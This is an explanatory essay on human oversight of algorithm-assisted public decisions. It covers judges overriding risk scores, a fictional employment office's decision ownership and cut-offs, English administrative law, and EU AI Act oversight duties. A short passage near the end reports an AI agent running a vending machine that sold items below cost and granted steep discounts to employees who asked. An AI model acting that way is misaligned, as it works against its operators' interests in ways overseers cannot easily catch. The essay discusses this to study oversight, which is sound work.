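It is hard to check how often an overseer's private information leads to a better decision. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of those 80 miss a court date or are arrested again. To evaluate the judge's overrides, we would need to know what would have happened if the algorithm had chosen which 80 to release. It would have released some people whom the judge detained, and nobody knows how they would have behaved.

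Because the court assigns cases to judges almost at random, different judges see similar defendants, and the more lenient judges release people whom stricter ones would have detained. Angelova and colleagues use the lenient judges' records to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. Without this estimate, anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges could be doing worse than the algorithm, depending on what one assumes about the detained defendants.

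The comparison also holds each judge's release rate fixed, so a judge does not count as less accurate just for wanting to release more people than the algorithm recommends. Accuracy depends on whether the judge chooses the right people to release.

About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by deciding their overrides at random. On average, the judges' discretion raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. But the remaining 10% did better than the algorithm and improved both accuracy and fairness.

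These better judges would be hard to pick in advance. They resembled the others in demographics, political affiliation and years of experience, though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They also overrode the algorithm about as often, and for similar-looking defendants. If the caseworkers in the fictional office were like these judges, two of the twenty would improve on the algorithm's decisions and eighteen would make them worse, and the director could not tell which were which by counting their overrides.

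The two groups of judges differed mainly in how they used private information. The less accurate judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address and too little to the aggravating factors officers noted in the report. They also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, they attached far more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the more accurate judges cared more about mental health, substance abuse and whether the defendant could afford to pay.

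Angelova and colleagues tested whether the judges they call less skilled had different objectives, rather than being worse at predicting. They repeated the analysis with different kinds of misconduct and for subgroups by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge, and the results were similar. Other objectives are therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, although these tests cannot rule out every private motive a judge might have.

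Evidence from other fields is also mixed. Hoffman, Kahn and Li found that hiring managers who often overrode a recommendation made worse hires. Abaluck and colleagues found that most departures from medical guidelines for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, had no measurable justification. But Finkelstein and colleagues found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, possibly because they know more. Agarwal and colleagues found that giving radiologists an algorithm's predictions did not make them more accurate on average unless they also got contextual information about the patient.

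An overseer's private information, even if good, may not benefit the principal when their priorities differ. Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, shows that the principal gains by leaving the decision to such an overseer only if the overseer's information could lead to two different decisions and the principal, given the same information, would agree with both.

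Suppose the director wants to offer a course to anyone with at least a 30% chance of benefiting, but a caseworker who dislikes the paperwork offers it only above 50%. The algorithm estimates one applicant's chance at 40%. If an interview would change this estimate to either 20% or 60%, the director should let the caseworker decide, because they would agree in both cases. If it would change the estimate only to 35% or 45%, the caseworker would refuse the course either way, while the director would have offered it.

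A better-informed caseworker can even do more harm. Suppose the algorithm puts an applicant at 55%. If a short interview moves the estimate to 52% or 58%, the applicant still gets the course. If a more revealing interview moves it to 45% or 65%, the caseworker will sometimes refuse a course that the director wanted to give. Xu's model assumes that the director knows the caseworker's priorities and how informative the interview is, which real directors rarely do. The model still helps explain how the same right to override can produce corrections in one office and drift in another.

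### Does a vague role cause the drift?

The studies described here show that real overrides can change group outcomes in ways that the people who set up the system did not choose, but none of them tested whether this happened because the role was vague. A test would have to change only the description of the role. For example, the fictional office could give ten caseworkers a note saying only that they make the final decision, and give the other ten a written list of permitted reasons for an override. If it assigned both the caseworkers and the cases at random, a difference in group rates between the two halves would be due to the notes.

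Kentucky comes closest, because the law changed what judges were told about the decision while the scores stayed the same. Albright considers two explanations for the effect, information and political cover, but the results also fit a third, that judges may have learned what the legislature wanted and been willing to follow it. The state had set the line far from existing practice. About 90% of defendants fell below it, although only 32% had previously been released without money bail. Matching existing practice would have required a cutoff score of 3 instead of 13. If judges responded because the line made the policy clear, then clear policy does affect what overseers decide.

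But the same recommendation also created a racial gap that had not existed before. The legislature told judges what it wanted for the typical low-risk or moderate-risk defendant but did little to limit the reasons for departing from it. One could conclude that the legislature specified only half of the judges' role, or equally that judges in different counties would have found reasons to depart whatever the law said. The data don't show which interpretation is right.

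The mid-Atlantic city shows that a clear purpose does not ensure good decisions. Its judges had explicit instructions to consider only the risk of misconduct, and not to decide simply on the basis of where a defendant lived. Most of them still did worse than the algorithm, and they gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, among other things. The instructions made clear what the decision was for, but they could not give judges the ability to recognise which of their own impressions were worth acting on.

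In an online experiment, Green and Chen varied how they presented an algorithm's risk assessment to laypeople and how they structured the interaction. The participants predicted the risk of releasing defendants or of lending money to applicants. For the pretrial task, Green and Chen built the assessment from the records of 47,141 defendants, using five features such as age and previous arrests, but not race.

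Almost every version of the experiment made the participants' predictions more accurate. However, participants could not tell how accurate they or the algorithm were in any version, or adjust how much they relied on the algorithm accordingly, and they showed racial bias in every version. The participants were laypeople on a website, not judges, and the experiment changed the format of the advice more than the participants' authority. Still, it suggests that some problems would remain even if the role were better described. This fits with the conclusion of *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) that people cannot reliably do what most oversight policies expect of them.

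Several other explanations could account for at least part of what the overseers did, and the best supported is incentives. A judge may lose an election for releasing someone who then commits a violent crime, but will probably never hear about detaining someone harmless, because a person in jail has no opportunity to prove the judge wrong. Judges in Virginia described this imbalance to Stevenson and Doleac, who expect recommendations to achieve little unless there is a meaningful penalty for departing from them. According to The Intercept, Kentucky had no such penalty and no oversight of how judges used the scores, and more than half of the initial improvement had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. The effect would probably have lasted longer if judges had only needed to know what the legislature wanted.

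Judges may also not understand the tool. *Breaking open the “black box”* (2018), by the Prison Policy Initiative, an advocacy group, cites a survey in which only 29% of Virginia judges said they were "very familiar" with their risk assessment, and 22% were unfamiliar or only slightly familiar with it. A judge who does not know that age already has a large weight in the score cannot sensibly decide whether to adjust for it. Training might solve this without changing the judge's authority.

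Workload is another plausible cause, though none of these studies varied it. Kentucky's judges usually decided over the phone, without the defendant present, so they had little chance to learn anything the officer had not told them. A list of good reasons for an override is of little use to overseers who don't have time to check whether any apply.

Overreliance means following an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies, which keeps overseers' decisions close to its recommendations even when those are wrong. It can explain why overseers fail to correct an algorithm, but not why judges in Kentucky and Virginia departed from algorithmic recommendations so often.

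The link between vague roles and value drift is therefore an inference. A reasonable version is that decisions shift because of overseers' own values, fear of blame or mistakes. A vague role does nothing to stop that shift, but it does not usually favour any particular direction itself. On this view, a written role will help most where overseers are willing and able to follow it but do not know what the organisation wants, and much less where they do know but have good reasons of their own to do something else.

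## Listing the decisions and giving each one an owner

An office must know which questions it has settled and which it has left to its caseworkers before it can tell them what it wants. The first step in writing a role specification is to list every decision that people make in building and running the system, and to name an owner for each. The owner is the person or body that holds the decision right, which means that others can advise or do the calculations, but the owner's answer stands until the owner changes it.

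The decision in a single case is only one entry on the list. Gaube and colleagues distinguish correcting single outputs, such as a radiologist changing one patient's AI-generated report, from "systemic" oversight, in which somebody monitors results across many cases and can retrain or redesign the system. Without that distinction, a caseworker could keep overriding the same wrong recommendation while nobody fixed the fault behind it. Tschiatschek and colleagues regard overseers as political decision-makers to some extent, so they ask for "a clear scope and clear limits" for them.

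For the fictional office, the finished list could look like this:

| Decision | What the office has settled | Owner | Who else takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | As many people as possible into work, with equal course rates for both groups | Director | Caseworkers and job seekers comment |
| Outcome predicted, and its stand-in | Whether a course would bring a lasting job; "lasting" means six months | Director | Designers show whom each measure would miss |
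| Features | Age, education, previous jobs, time out of work | Director | Designers test them; a lawyer checks them |
| Weights on competing values | One point of gap between the groups counts as much as 20 people in work; a course wrongly withheld is 1.5 times as bad as a needless one | Director | Designers work out the consequences |
| Cut-off | 0.4 | Director | Designers calculate it from the weights |
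| Exceptions | Which kinds of reason justify an override | Director | Caseworkers propose reasons |
| Single case | Course or no course for this person | Caseworker | Colleagues advise on request |
| Stopping the system | Recommendations can stop the same day; caseworkers then decide without them | Duty manager | Anyone can report a fault |
| Restarting it | Only after a test shows that the fault has gone | Director | Designers run the test |
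| Changes to the role | Anything that alters what caseworkers may do, including changes to their screens | Director | Caseworkers comment first |

The director owns most of the decisions on the list because this office has a single strategic decision maker. Elsewhere, a statute might set the aim, or a professional body might decide which exceptions are proper.

The second entry needs a stand-in measure. The director wants to know whether a course would get someone a lasting job that they would not otherwise have found, but nobody can observe the same person both taking the course and not taking it. The designers therefore compare past job seekers who took a course with similar people who did not, and count a job as lasting after six months. Under that rule, a builder who works on two sites for five months each counts as a failure. A three-month rule would count the builder as a success, along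 with some people who soon lost their jobs. The designers can calculate how many people each rule would affect, but the director has to decide which mistake is more acceptable.

The office should also record why it left a fact out of the algorithm's features. Debts may be missing because no database holds them, in which case a caseworker who learns about them in conversation has useful information that isn't in the algorithm's inputs. But if the office left out citizenship because it decided that citizenship should not affect who gets a course, a caseworker who takes it into account is undoing that decision. Without the record, a caseworker can't tell which reason applies, because the inputs only show that the fact is missing.

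Suspension has two entries because stopping the system and restarting it need different owners. A duty manager can stop it quickly on a suspicion, and if the suspicion is mistaken, the office loses a few days of recommendations. Restarting it too early could send thousands of people the wrong decision.

### Where the cut-off comes from

The cut-off follows directly from a value judgment, although it looks like the most technical entry in the table. Let p be the estimated probability that a job seeker would benefit from a course. The office can make two mistakes: giving a course to someone who would not benefit, with a loss N in money and months of that person's time, or withholding a course from someone who would have benefited, with a loss W.

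If the office gives the course, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)N. If it withholds the course, the expected cost is pW. Giving the course is at least as good when

(1 − p)N ≤ pW,

which rearranges to

p ≥ N / (N + W).

The cut-off is therefore the harm of a needless course divided by the sum of that harm and the harm of wrongly withholding a course. Only the ratio of the two harms matters, so nobody has to express them in euros. The director thinks wrongly withholding a course is 1.5 times as bad as giving a needless one, so her cut-off is 1 / (1 + 1.5) = 0.4. A caseworker who thinks a needless course is 1.5 times as bad as one wrongly withheld gets 1.5 / (1.5 + 1) = 0.6.

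Suppose the director and the caseworker both accept an estimate of 0.5 for an applicant. For the director, giving the course has an expected loss of 0.5 and withholding it has an expected loss of 0.75. For the caseworker, the figures are reversed. The director would give the course and the caseworker would refuse it, and neither has made a factual error. They could not work out which cut-off is right by learning more about the applicant.

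If 1,200 of the office's 10,000 monthly job seekers have estimates between 0.4 and 0.6, each of the twenty caseworkers handles about 60 of them. A caseworker who uses a cutoff of 0.6 refuses courses to about 60 people a month whom the director wanted to train. If all twenty do so, the office gives 2,800 courses a month instead of 4,000, and an auditor who checked the caseworkers' facts would find no errors.

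The formula assumes that the estimates are accurate, that correct decisions have no downside, that each kind of mistake is equally bad whoever it affects, and that the office has enough courses. Suppose there is money for only 3,400 courses, and the 1,200 estimates are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6. The cut-off then has to rise to 0.5, where the office acts as if the two kinds of mistake were equally bad. Whoever set the budget has overruled the director's weights, perhaps without knowing they existed.

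A common cut-off also gives the two groups equal rates only if the same share of each has estimates above it. In the fictional office, that share is 40% in both groups (its match with the 0.4 cut-off is a coincidence). If past discrimination by employers had lowered the disadvantaged group's estimates, the director would have to choose between a common cut-off and equal rates. A designer who applied 0.4 to everyone would have made that choice for the director.

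### Policy in other settings

*Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2019) describes a cut-off that a supplier chose. Amazon sold its face-recognition software, Rekognition, with a default threshold of 80% for declaring a match. Its documentation suggested such a threshold for a photo app that looks for similar family members, and recommended at least 99% for many police uses. At 80%, researchers from the American Civil Liberties Union found that the software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with people in a database of arrests. A disproportionate number of the 28 were African-American or Latino. A police force that kept the default would have accepted a trade-off between missed suspects and false matches that nobody had chosen for police work.

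Mulligan and Bamberger's other examples concern earlier stages of design. The US Department of Agriculture used a system to look for fraud in food-stamp payments, and in 2002 the department disqualified several shops that served mainly Muslim East African communities. It counted large purchases a few minutes apart and payments in whole dollars among the signs of fraud. But many of the customers shopped in groups, made few trips because they had no transport, and ordered meat by the dollar rather than by the pound. Mulligan and Bamberger argue that choosing between one model for all shoppers and separate models for different populations is a policy decision.

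Choosing a stand-in can have equally large effects. Designers of tools that predict reoffending usually use new arrests, because nobody has a record of every crime. Arrests depend partly on where police patrol, so people from heavily policed neighbourhoods look more dangerous than others who behave the same way. The type of model matters too. PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts to police departments, adapted a model of earthquake aftershocks, and so assumed that one crime sets off others nearby in much the same way.

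The director does not need to approve every technical setting. Many have no noticeable effect on who gets a course, and a director who had to sign off hundreds of them would soon sign without reading. The office could ask the designers to vary each setting within a reasonable range and count how many recommendations change in each group. The director should decide on a setting if changing it would alter the result for 300 people, while the designers can keep control of one that affects only the running time.

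### How designers and vendors end up deciding

When nobody assigns these choices, whoever has to make the software work ends up making them. Bovens and Zouridis (2002) describe in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* how this happened in the Dutch student-grant service. Its officials once had so much freedom that they sometimes gave a girl a smaller grant than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One department head saw a student arrive by car and decided that the student could pay for college without help.

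The service began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print decisions. To automate one step, it had to standardise the steps before it, and this left officials less freedom. By the early 1980s they were still formally responsible for each application, but in practice they pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal. A 1986 law set out the assessment in detail, and from then on a person looked at an application only if the student objected.

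Bovens and Zouridis see gains in this, since a grant no longer depended on whether an official happened to look out of the window. But discretion had moved to the system designers, legal staff and IT experts who turned the law into software. They had to decide what vague terms meant and how to connect one process to another. They built one reading of the travel expense rules into the system, and an administrative court rejected it. A misreading in the software affects every student to whom the rule applies, while an official's misreading affects only that official's cases.

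The argument concerns large agencies that process thousands of cases under detailed legal rules, and Bovens and Zouridis leave open whether the same would happen in teaching, nursing or policing. An employment service is somewhere in between, because its caseworkers still meet people and use their judgment, but designers have already settled many of the questions behind the score.

Those designers often work for another organisation. *Public Procurement for Responsible AI?* (2024) cites a 2023 statement by the US senator Gary Peters that commercial vendors had supplied over half of the AI tools used by federal agencies. Experts believe the share is higher in state and local government, where fewer people have the skills to build such tools.

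According to Mulligan and Bamberger, buying a system makes its policy choices hard to see. Procurement rules cover matters such as price and fair competition, and usually only a losing bidder can challenge the result. US federal law also exempts contracts and agency management from the public consultation it requires for many new rules. Officials may regard the software as a tool for carrying out existing policy. Even those who suspect that it involves new policy choices may lack the skills to examine it or find that the vendor keeps the code secret.

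Wisconsin bought a risk assessment called COMPAS and used it in sentencing. When a defendant named Loomis challenged its use, no court, including the state's supreme court, could establish how the software used gender. The question has constitutional importance, but Mulligan and Bamberger found no evidence that the state had ever deliberated about it. They conclude that Wisconsin left the decision to the vendor.

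They also report a study by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who requested records about six algorithmic programs from 42 agencies in 23 states. Only Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided both its algorithm and substantial detail about its development. Most of the agencies had no record of what problem the model was meant to solve or how to measure its success, so they could not have filled in even the first entry of the office's table. The requests predate 2020, and missing paperwork does not prove that nobody thought about the aim. But an overseer who joined such an agency later could not have looked it up.

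Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to treat the adoption of such systems as policymaking, with public involvement and help from shared teams of technical experts. They also recommend "contestable design", which lets a system's users see and question its value-laden settings. Someone in the agency still has to do this work. Tech Policy Press' *Want Accountable AI in Government?* leaves open who in a local government has the capacity and leverage to manage the risks of purchased AI, and how to review proposals that bypass the usual tender.

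The fictional office needs to ask about this before it signs a contract, when the director can require the vendor to list every setting that affects recommendations, with its default value, and to let the office change each one. After signing, the office has much less leverage, and the director may be responsible for a cut-off that only the vendor can change.

### What the law lets an office assign

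An organisation can't always choose who owns a decision. If a statute gives a discretion to a particular office-holder, English administrative law doesn't let a designer decide in advance how it will be used, or let the office-holder hand it to someone else. Oswald (2018) saw these long-standing rules as a promising way to regulate algorithm-assisted decisions, because they already govern how people use state power.

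*AI and Public Law* (Sales, 2025), a lecture by a justice of the UK Supreme Court, applies both rules to automated decisions. The rule on delegation requires the person named in a statute to actually take the decision. Sales mentions *Walsh*, in which a Home Secretary had acted as a "rubber stamp" for other people's advice. The *Carltona* doctrine, named after a 1943 case, lets authorised officials decide on a minister's behalf, but Sales warns against assuming that it extends to an automated system.

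An algorithm can still lawfully assist a human decision maker. In Sales's view, that person should be able to show that they exercised meaningful oversight, had the authority and competence to change the decision, and considered all the relevant data. A caseworker who only presses "accept", as the Dutch officials did, would struggle to show any of this.

The rule against fettering a discretion, or binding it in advance, allows an authority to have a general policy as long as it remains willing to listen to reasons for an exception. Singh (2025) applied the rule in the Court of Appeal in *Hippolyte v Secretary of State for the Home Department*. Jeanell Hippolyte had asked for permission to stay in the United Kingdom under the Windrush Scheme, which mainly serves long-settled Commonwealth migrants without papers. The Home Secretary refused because Hippolyte had not lived in the country continuously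 for the required period. An immigration statute gave the Home Secretary discretion to waive that requirement, but she had not considered using it.

The High Court held that this was unlawful but left the refusal in place because the outcome would very probably have been the same. Capsticks' *Discretion restated* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the Court of Appeal disagreed with leaving the refusal in place. A court that finds a failure to exercise discretion should normally cancel the decision and send the case back, without predicting what the decision maker would have decided. Hippolyte may still be refused. The judgment concerned a rigid rule, but Capsticks connects it to AI and warns against a "computer says no" approach.

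Suppose a statute says a caseworker "may" award a training course. The director can publish 0.4 as the normal cut-off, but a designer can't make it absolute by disabling the "award" button for everyone below it. A strict quota on overrides could also remove the caseworker's discretion once it was used up. If the statute instead gives the discretion to the director, who authorises caseworkers to use it, the director has more room to instruct them. If everyone who meets fixed conditions is entitled to a course, there is no discretion to restrict.

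The caseworker with the reverse weights still cannot apply 0.6 to everybody. That would replace the director's general rule with the caseworker's own inflexible one. Sales notes that the Supreme Court has sometimes recognised a person's right to a decision in line with the state's own policy. The caseworker's discretion is for reasons that concern the applicant, such as an illness that the algorithm could not take into account.

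The reach of these rules is uncertain. Sales was giving a lecture, not a judgment, and expects courts to work out the details case by case. Butler (2025), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government*, argues that the English rule against delegation has become permissive in practice and will have serious difficulty accommodating algorithms. The rules also concern public powers, so a private bank can generally bind its loan officers as tightly as it likes, subject to other law, including the separate EU duties of providers and deployers.

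### Signs of a bad list

A decision without an owner often shows up as a default setting that nobody can explain. The fictional office's software might sort each caseworker's queue by score, so people with low scores always come up at the end of the day, when the caseworker is tired and in a hurry. The director never asked for this, and the vendor may have considered it a convenience. To find these decisions, somebody has to review the software's settings and screens and ask who chose each one and when.

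Two owners can each do their job properly and still produce a result that neither intended. If the director sets the cut-off at 0.4 and the head of finance pays for 3,400 courses, 600 more people will qualify than there are courses. More junior staff will then find a way to refuse 600 people, probably by using a rule that isn't on the list. The office should decide beforehand which of the two figures must change if they conflict, and who can change it.

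An owner who can't take the decision is the hardest fault to notice, because the list of decisions and owners still looks complete. Gaube and colleagues warn that an organisation can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do it, which creates an illusion of control. They point out that to intervene effectively, people must understand when to act and have enough control to do so. A director who owns the features but has no contractual right to see them lacks both that understanding and that control.

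A trial run will reveal most of these cases. The director could ask to move the cut-off from 0.4 to 0.45 on a test copy of the system, and note who has to agree and how long the change takes. If the vendor quotes a fee and a six-week wait, the office should renegotiate the contract or record that, for now, the vendor controls the cut-off.

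## Stating what the human is there for and what the law requires

The director's list assigns individual cases to caseworkers, but they also need to know why a person, rather than the algorithm, makes the decision. If the office wants caseworkers to catch wrong recommendations, they need facts that the algorithm lacks and the power to change the result. The director can then judge them by how often their overrides turn out right. If the office wants them to explain decisions to job seekers, they need to know how the algorithm produced the score. Counting correct overrides would not measure how well they explain decisions, because a refusal can be right and badly explained.

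The purpose also affects which overrides count as value drift. Suppose a caseworker gives a course to someone just below the cut-off who has spent years caring for a sick parent. That is proper if the office put caseworkers there to allow for hardship. If they are there only to correct factual errors, the decision changes the director's policy for one person, and a few hundred such decisions change it for a group.

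*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) observes that lawmakers who require human involvement rarely explain what they want the human to do. Without that explanation, nobody can tell whether adding a human has helped. The paper defines a human in the loop as an individual involved in a single algorithmic decision, which covers the caseworker but not the director.

### Nine purposes

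Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine purposes a human can serve, and one person often serves several at once. They specify the necessary powers for only a few of these purposes; the other entries in the last column follow from the purpose.

| Role | Example | What the person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective: improve the decisions | A reviewer checks accusations of benefit fraud | Relevant facts and the power to change the result |
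| Resilience: take over or stop the system when it fails | A pilot takes control from a faulty autopilot | A way to stop the system or run it by hand |
| Justificatory: give reasons | An official explains why a prisoner didn't get parole | Insight into the decision, but no power to change it |
| Dignitary: treat the person with respect | A judge hears a defendant before passing sentence | Time to listen and, on some views, power to act on what they hear |
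| Accountability: answer for the result | A doctor consults software but makes the final decision | Power, information, judgment and time, if the blame is to be fair |
| Stand-in: show that somebody has done something about automation | A reviewer whom a rule requires without saying why | Only to be present |
| Friction: slow the system down | A person has to approve each high-speed share trade | Power to hold up the process |
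| "Warm body": keep a human job | A driver stays in an automated lorry | A post |
| Interface: connect people with the system | A tax adviser enters a client's details and explains the result | Access to the software and a grasp of its terms |

The most familiar reason to involve a human is to correct the system's mistakes. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS that, with no human involved, flagged people for fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that often nobody checked, and began to take money from the wages and tax refunds of those who did not reply. A later audit found that 93% of these fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% where a person had reviewed the case. After a class action, the state promised to involve a person in every fraud finding. The cases that reached reviewers may have differed from the rest, so the audit doesn't prove that review halved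 the error rate, and 44% is still a high rate of wrongful accusation.

A recommendation can also be sound in general and wrong for one person. Crootof and colleagues imagine software that estimates the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that a blood transfusion is available. The doctor has to adjust the estimate for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions. They add that such adjustments easily go too far. Everybody's circumstances are unusual in some way, and an office that made an exception for each person would lose the benefit of treating like cases alike.

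Lawmakers may also want a human to correct bias. Facial recognition makes more mistakes with Black women than with white men, which may be why the EU and Colorado wanted a person to verify its matches. That can work when the bias produces a wrong match that the reviewer can see. In the fictional office, the bias is a difference between group rates, and a caseworker who sees 25 members of the disadvantaged group a month can't reliably detect it. A director who wants caseworkers to correct such bias has to show them figures for the whole office, or give the task to somebody else.

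Dignity is harder to translate into specific duties. On a strong view, a decision about a person's life shows more respect just because a human took part in it. On a weaker view, the respect comes from what the human does, such as listening or letting the person contest the result. A caseworker who kindly reads out the algorithm's refusal satisfies the strong view, but to satisfy the weaker one, the caseworker must also be able to act on the person's reply.

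Giving reasons has a similar problem. Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman in which people regarded legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved. Having a human involved can therefore make a decision more acceptable whether or not the explanation is true. A caseworker who doesn't know how the score was produced can only make up an explanation that fits the result.

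### Correcting errors and taking the blame

An organisation that wants an overseer to correct errors has to give them power, information and time, but it can leave these out if it only wants somebody to blame. M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang call such a person a "liability sponge", who takes on the legal and moral responsibility for an accident. Elish also uses the term "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash, because the operator protects the people who designed, bought or installed the system by taking the blame.

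Crootof and colleagues describe the 2017 collision of the US destroyer *John McCain*, which killed ten sailors. A new navigation system had proved prone to errors, so the captain ran it in manual mode. He did not know that this removed safeguards and let helmsmen transfer control of the steering without noticing. The Navy charged him with homicide. It also committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same system, and no one who had developed or installed the technology had faced any known consequences.

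Blame also gives overseers a reason not to correct errors. Suppose a caseworker thinks there is a 70% chance that a recommendation is wrong, and both possible mistakes would do equal harm. The caseworker should override it. But suppose the office blames caseworkers ten times as much for a bad override as for a bad recommendation they followed, because in the second case they can point to the score. The expected blame is 0.3 × 10 = 3 for overriding and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for following, so a caseworker who wants to stay out of trouble follows. If p is the probability that the recommendation is wrong, an override is worth the risk to the caseworker only when

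10(1 − p) < p,

or when p is above 10/11, about 91%. The office would lose every useful override between 50% and 91%, and its records would show a caseworker who agrees with the algorithm.

The ratio of ten is invented, but the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, has described the same hesitation. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns that operators may hesitate to override a recommendation because they fear the consequences if it later proves correct.

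People can also present one purpose as another. Professionals who want to keep their jobs have a strong incentive to argue that they are needed to catch errors, and Crootof and colleagues include lawyers and legal academics among them. Sometimes a post serves both purposes. But unless someone admits that it exists partly to protect employment, nobody will ask whether a better algorithm would reduce errors more than the extra person does.

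### Adding a human to make up for a machine

Engineers have long listed what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at", or MABA-MABA for short. Crootof and colleagues use "the MABA-MABA trap" for the mistake of adding a human to make up for something an algorithm does badly, such as understanding context. This treats the human and the algorithm as separate parts whose strengths add up. But automation changes the human's job, often by leaving people with tasks they do badly, such as staying alert while nothing happens.

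During the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the staff took actions that uncovered the reactor core, which looked like human error. But their instruments showed an open valve as closed, and they had no instrument that could tell them whether water covered the core. Having a competent person in the control room was not enough, because that person could see only what the equipment displayed.

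An employment office has more time than a reactor crew, but it can make the same mistake. Suppose its algorithm doesn't consider job seekers' debts, so the director relies on caseworkers to ask about them. Because the software saves time, the director also shortens interviews from thirty minutes to ten, but job seekers rarely mention debts in the first ten minutes. The shorter interviews remove the caseworkers' opportunity to collect the information they are there to supply.

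Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to regulate the whole system, including its screens, training and organisation, rather than only the person in it. They take no joint position on whether a human or an algorithm should make any particular decision, and admit that they generally disagree about this.

### Individual justice and managerial convenience

Reuben Binns's *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2020) argues, in Green's summary, that individual justice requires human judgment where a decision involves ethical and contextual analysis. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, builds on Binns in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a draft guide published for consultation. In the guide, the algorithm reflects general patterns and the human attends to the circumstances of the case. In one example, a warehouse algorithm marks an employee as an underperformer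 for clocking in late, but a human assessor checks the calendar and sees that the employee had a dentist's appointment.

This purpose can justify including a human even where the algorithm is more accurate on average, because the employee has a claim to a decision about what happened that morning, which the formula F can't measure. But individual justice makes it harder to treat everyone equally. Green describes this dilemma for front-line officials, who must follow rules so that everyone is treated equally and also respond to each person's situation. An applicant who speaks up in the interview may also get more individual justice than one who is too embarrassed to mention an illness that would have changed the decision.

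Goldenfein, in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* (automated decision-making), doubts that such ideals explain why oversight is so common. In Goldenfein's account, the law treats the human as a final decision-maker, a system operator or a supply chain input, and each form lets an organisation arrange work and liability differently. In the fictional office, the caseworker is a final decision-maker, and the duty manager who can stop the system is closer to a system operator. If the vendor paid people to check scores before delivering them, their work would be a supply chain input, and the job seeker would probably never hear of them.

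Goldenfein concludes that managers use oversight to balance compliance, efficiency and liability. This explains why organisations keep paying for overseers who may not improve decisions. Goldenfein relies partly on studies that "consistently" find no improvement in performance, but also criticises empirical research for drawing general conclusions from highly stylised experiments. If that criticism is right, the studies can't show that oversight generally fails to improve performance either. Goldenfein has better support for the claim that the three positions differ too much for a single idea of "the human overseer" to cover them.

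The director could state the caseworkers' role in a few lines. Caseworkers are there mainly to change a recommendation when they know something relevant about the applicant that the algorithm did not use. They also explain the decision. They are not there to change the balance between groups, and they are not accountable for faults in the algorithm. If they don't have time to both correct and explain, correcting comes first. Another office could reasonably choose the opposite order.

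### The EU's AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act requires human oversight of systems that it classes as high-risk. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, which is different from the director's aim. A caseworker who overrides a recommendation because it discriminates unlawfully serves the Act's aim, even if fewer people find work as a result. This is not drift, because the director has no right to set non-discrimination aside.

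The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the official text. The provider must deliver the system in such a way that the overseer can, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand its capacities and limitations and monitor how it works, so as to detect faults
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
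- interrupt the system safely with a stop mechanism

The wording of the last two abilities follows BAUER GROUP's *Human Oversight*, a company compliance guide. The five abilities serve quite different purposes. For example, overriding an output is corrective, while a stop mechanism provides resilience.

The provider can build an override into the system but can't choose who will use it. *Human oversight*, a guide to the adopted Act, explains that Article 26(2) makes the deployer responsible for the overseers' competence, training, authority and support. In the fictional office, the vendor would have to make overrides possible, and the director would have to appoint caseworkers with the authority to use them. Crootof and colleagues used the 2021 draft of the Act as an example of how not to regulate. The adopted version is more detailed, so some of their criticism may no longer apply.

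The Act does not specify when an overseer should override the system or how much time they need to decide. It requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, but being aware of the bias does not ensure that they resist it. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), clear standards for when oversight is effective still need to be defined.

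Organisations have longer to prepare than the Act first allowed. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Council of the EU's *Timeline* now gives 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The fictional office would probably have to meet the earlier date, since the stand-alone fields include employment, education and access to essential services, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The amending regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

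The same regulation softens a separate duty on providers and deployers, who previously had to ensure that their staff had enough "AI literacy" and now must take measures to support its development. An office could satisfy that with a course that teaches caseworkers little. Article 26(2) places more specific duties on deployers of high-risk systems, so a director should plan training around those.

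Software that acts over a long period is harder still to oversee. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act's oversight duties fit such agents badly, because their makers intend them to work largely without people. It describes how Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked, but no single output was an obvious one to override. Article 14's list of abilities is better suited to the much easier job of a caseworker who gets one recommendation per applicant.

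### Data protection law and the SCHUFA ruling

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions, but under some of them the person can still demand human intervention afterwards.

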